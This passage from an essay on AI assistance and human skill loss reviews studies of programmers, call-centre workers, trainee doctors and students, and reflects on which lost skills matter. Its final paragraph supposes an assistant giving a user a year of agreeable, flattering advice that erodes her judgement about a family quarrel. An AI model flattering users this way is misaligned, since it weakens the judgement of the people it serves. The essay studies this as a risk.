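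Shen, who worked on the study through an Anthropic fellowship, and Tamkin, who works at Anthropic, also watched recordings of the programmers' screens. They identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How participants used the AI | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
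| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The group without AI took about 23 minutes, and only the people who handed over all the coding were much faster. Those who used AI to understand the code learned about as much as people without it, or more. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may already have been more curious or more able. The groups are also tiny, and the best score is the average of two people.

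Unlike the school students, these programmers seem to have noticed the difference. The group without AI reported learning more, and some AI users wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But the programmers reported this after the quiz, which may have shown them what they had missed, and Ruth takes no similar test of what she can still write alone.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the researchers paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible. People learning tools for their own jobs would have more reason to study them. But the assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older model, and responded only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using newer systems that do most of the programming.

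### When people did better afterwards

Some people keep the skills they gain from using AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped call-centre workers resolve 15% more problems on average. When the software went down, workers who had used it still did better than before they had it. They had apparently learned from the advice it gave them during calls.

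Trainee doctors may also learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI detection. With only six doctors, differences in talent could explain this. The result is compatible with the fall among experienced doctors, because a trainee may learn what an adenoma looks like from the marks on the screen, while an expert who already knows this may start to search less carefully.

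*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a supervised study by Contractor and Reves. In that study, people who kept doing the thinking, for example by asking for explanations, did as well or better without AI afterwards and also worked more efficiently.

Shen and Tamkin describe research on consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI, but not once they no longer had access to it. The consultants neither gained lasting ability nor lost any, and the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

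### Hints, explanations and finished answers

Whether people learn seems to depend largely on how much of the thinking they still do. The Turkish experiment gives the best evidence, because Bastani and colleagues, not the students, decided who got hints and who got answers. Hints prevented the harm that answers caused, but students who got hints ended up no better at mathematics than those without AI, even though they had done much better on the practice problems.

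Retyping AI-written code doesn't seem to help people learn. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it. An assistant that made users retype its code would slow them down, but they might learn nothing from the retyping.

The same idea can apply to moral judgement. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, imagine Flora, who has just heard her friends argue about meat and doesn't know what to order for lunch. An AI system that knew her values could tell her what to choose. It could also help her beforehand by pointing out conflicts among her beliefs or training her to notice what she thinks matters. O'Neill and colleagues warn that users of such systems might adopt beliefs without adequate reasons. Training seems less risky in this respect, and Flora could still use what she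 had learned when the system was switched off.

Researchers know much less about what happens over years of ordinary use. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer groups of learners practise in a different style from earlier ones, one consistent with AI use. Its tests rule out some other explanations, but they don't show that AI caused the change. It is also difficult to keep a comparison group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without it used it anyway.

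*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* says the evidence of harm would be stronger if people who delegated more to AI did worse without it, if this held in several places and after allowing for differences between users, and if experiments confirmed it. It expects the effects to vary with the task, the user's expertise and the amount delegated. It adds that institutions can measure how much AI raises trained workers' output, but seldom measure what trainees fail to learn. An employer could therefore see the gains years before noticing a shortage of people able to check the work.

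We also don't know how easily lost ability returns. The Turkish and American experiments tested people soon after they had used AI, and the colonoscopy study didn't follow doctors who had stopped using it. Experienced doctors might regain their skill quickly with practice, whereas someone who never learned would have to start from the beginning.

### Which skills a person can afford to lose

*Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill does not always disempower people. Its example is that most sailors can no longer navigate by the stars, and few of them mind. A sailor with satellite navigation still knows where she is and can still go where she wants. On this view, losing the skill disempowers her only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge it by her own values or to act on those values.

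This seems a good way to decide which losses deserve most attention, but other losses can still reduce welfare. A sailor who loved steering by the stars has lost something she valued. An objective list theory of welfare that includes achievement might count the lost skill against her welfare even if she doesn't care. The satellite signal could also fail at sea, so the old skill is worth keeping, at least for somebody on board.

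It can be hard to tell which kind of skill a user might lose. Ruth would lose little if she forgot how to lay out a budget table. Writing a eulogy for her father can look like similar office work, but she may work out what he meant to her by choosing what to say. If she approves a finished draft instead, she might never do that thinking, and she could easily mistake the view of him in the draft for her own.

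A technical skill can also become important because someone has to check the AI's work. Most people can judge their own lives well without being able to find errors in code, but a programmer responsible for AI-written code needs that ability to tell whether the code is correct. Of the abilities Shen and Tamkin tested, this one showed the largest gap. The doctor's case is similar, except that her patients suffer most of the harm if she misses something, and they may not know that she has become worse at spotting problems without AI.

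Lost judgement is also harder to recover than a lost skill, because people may not notice that they have lost it. A sailor who misses navigating by the stars can relearn it from a book. But if a year of agreeable advice from an assistant has made Ruth less able to see her own part in a quarrel, she may think her brother has become unreasonable and ask the same assistant what to do about him.
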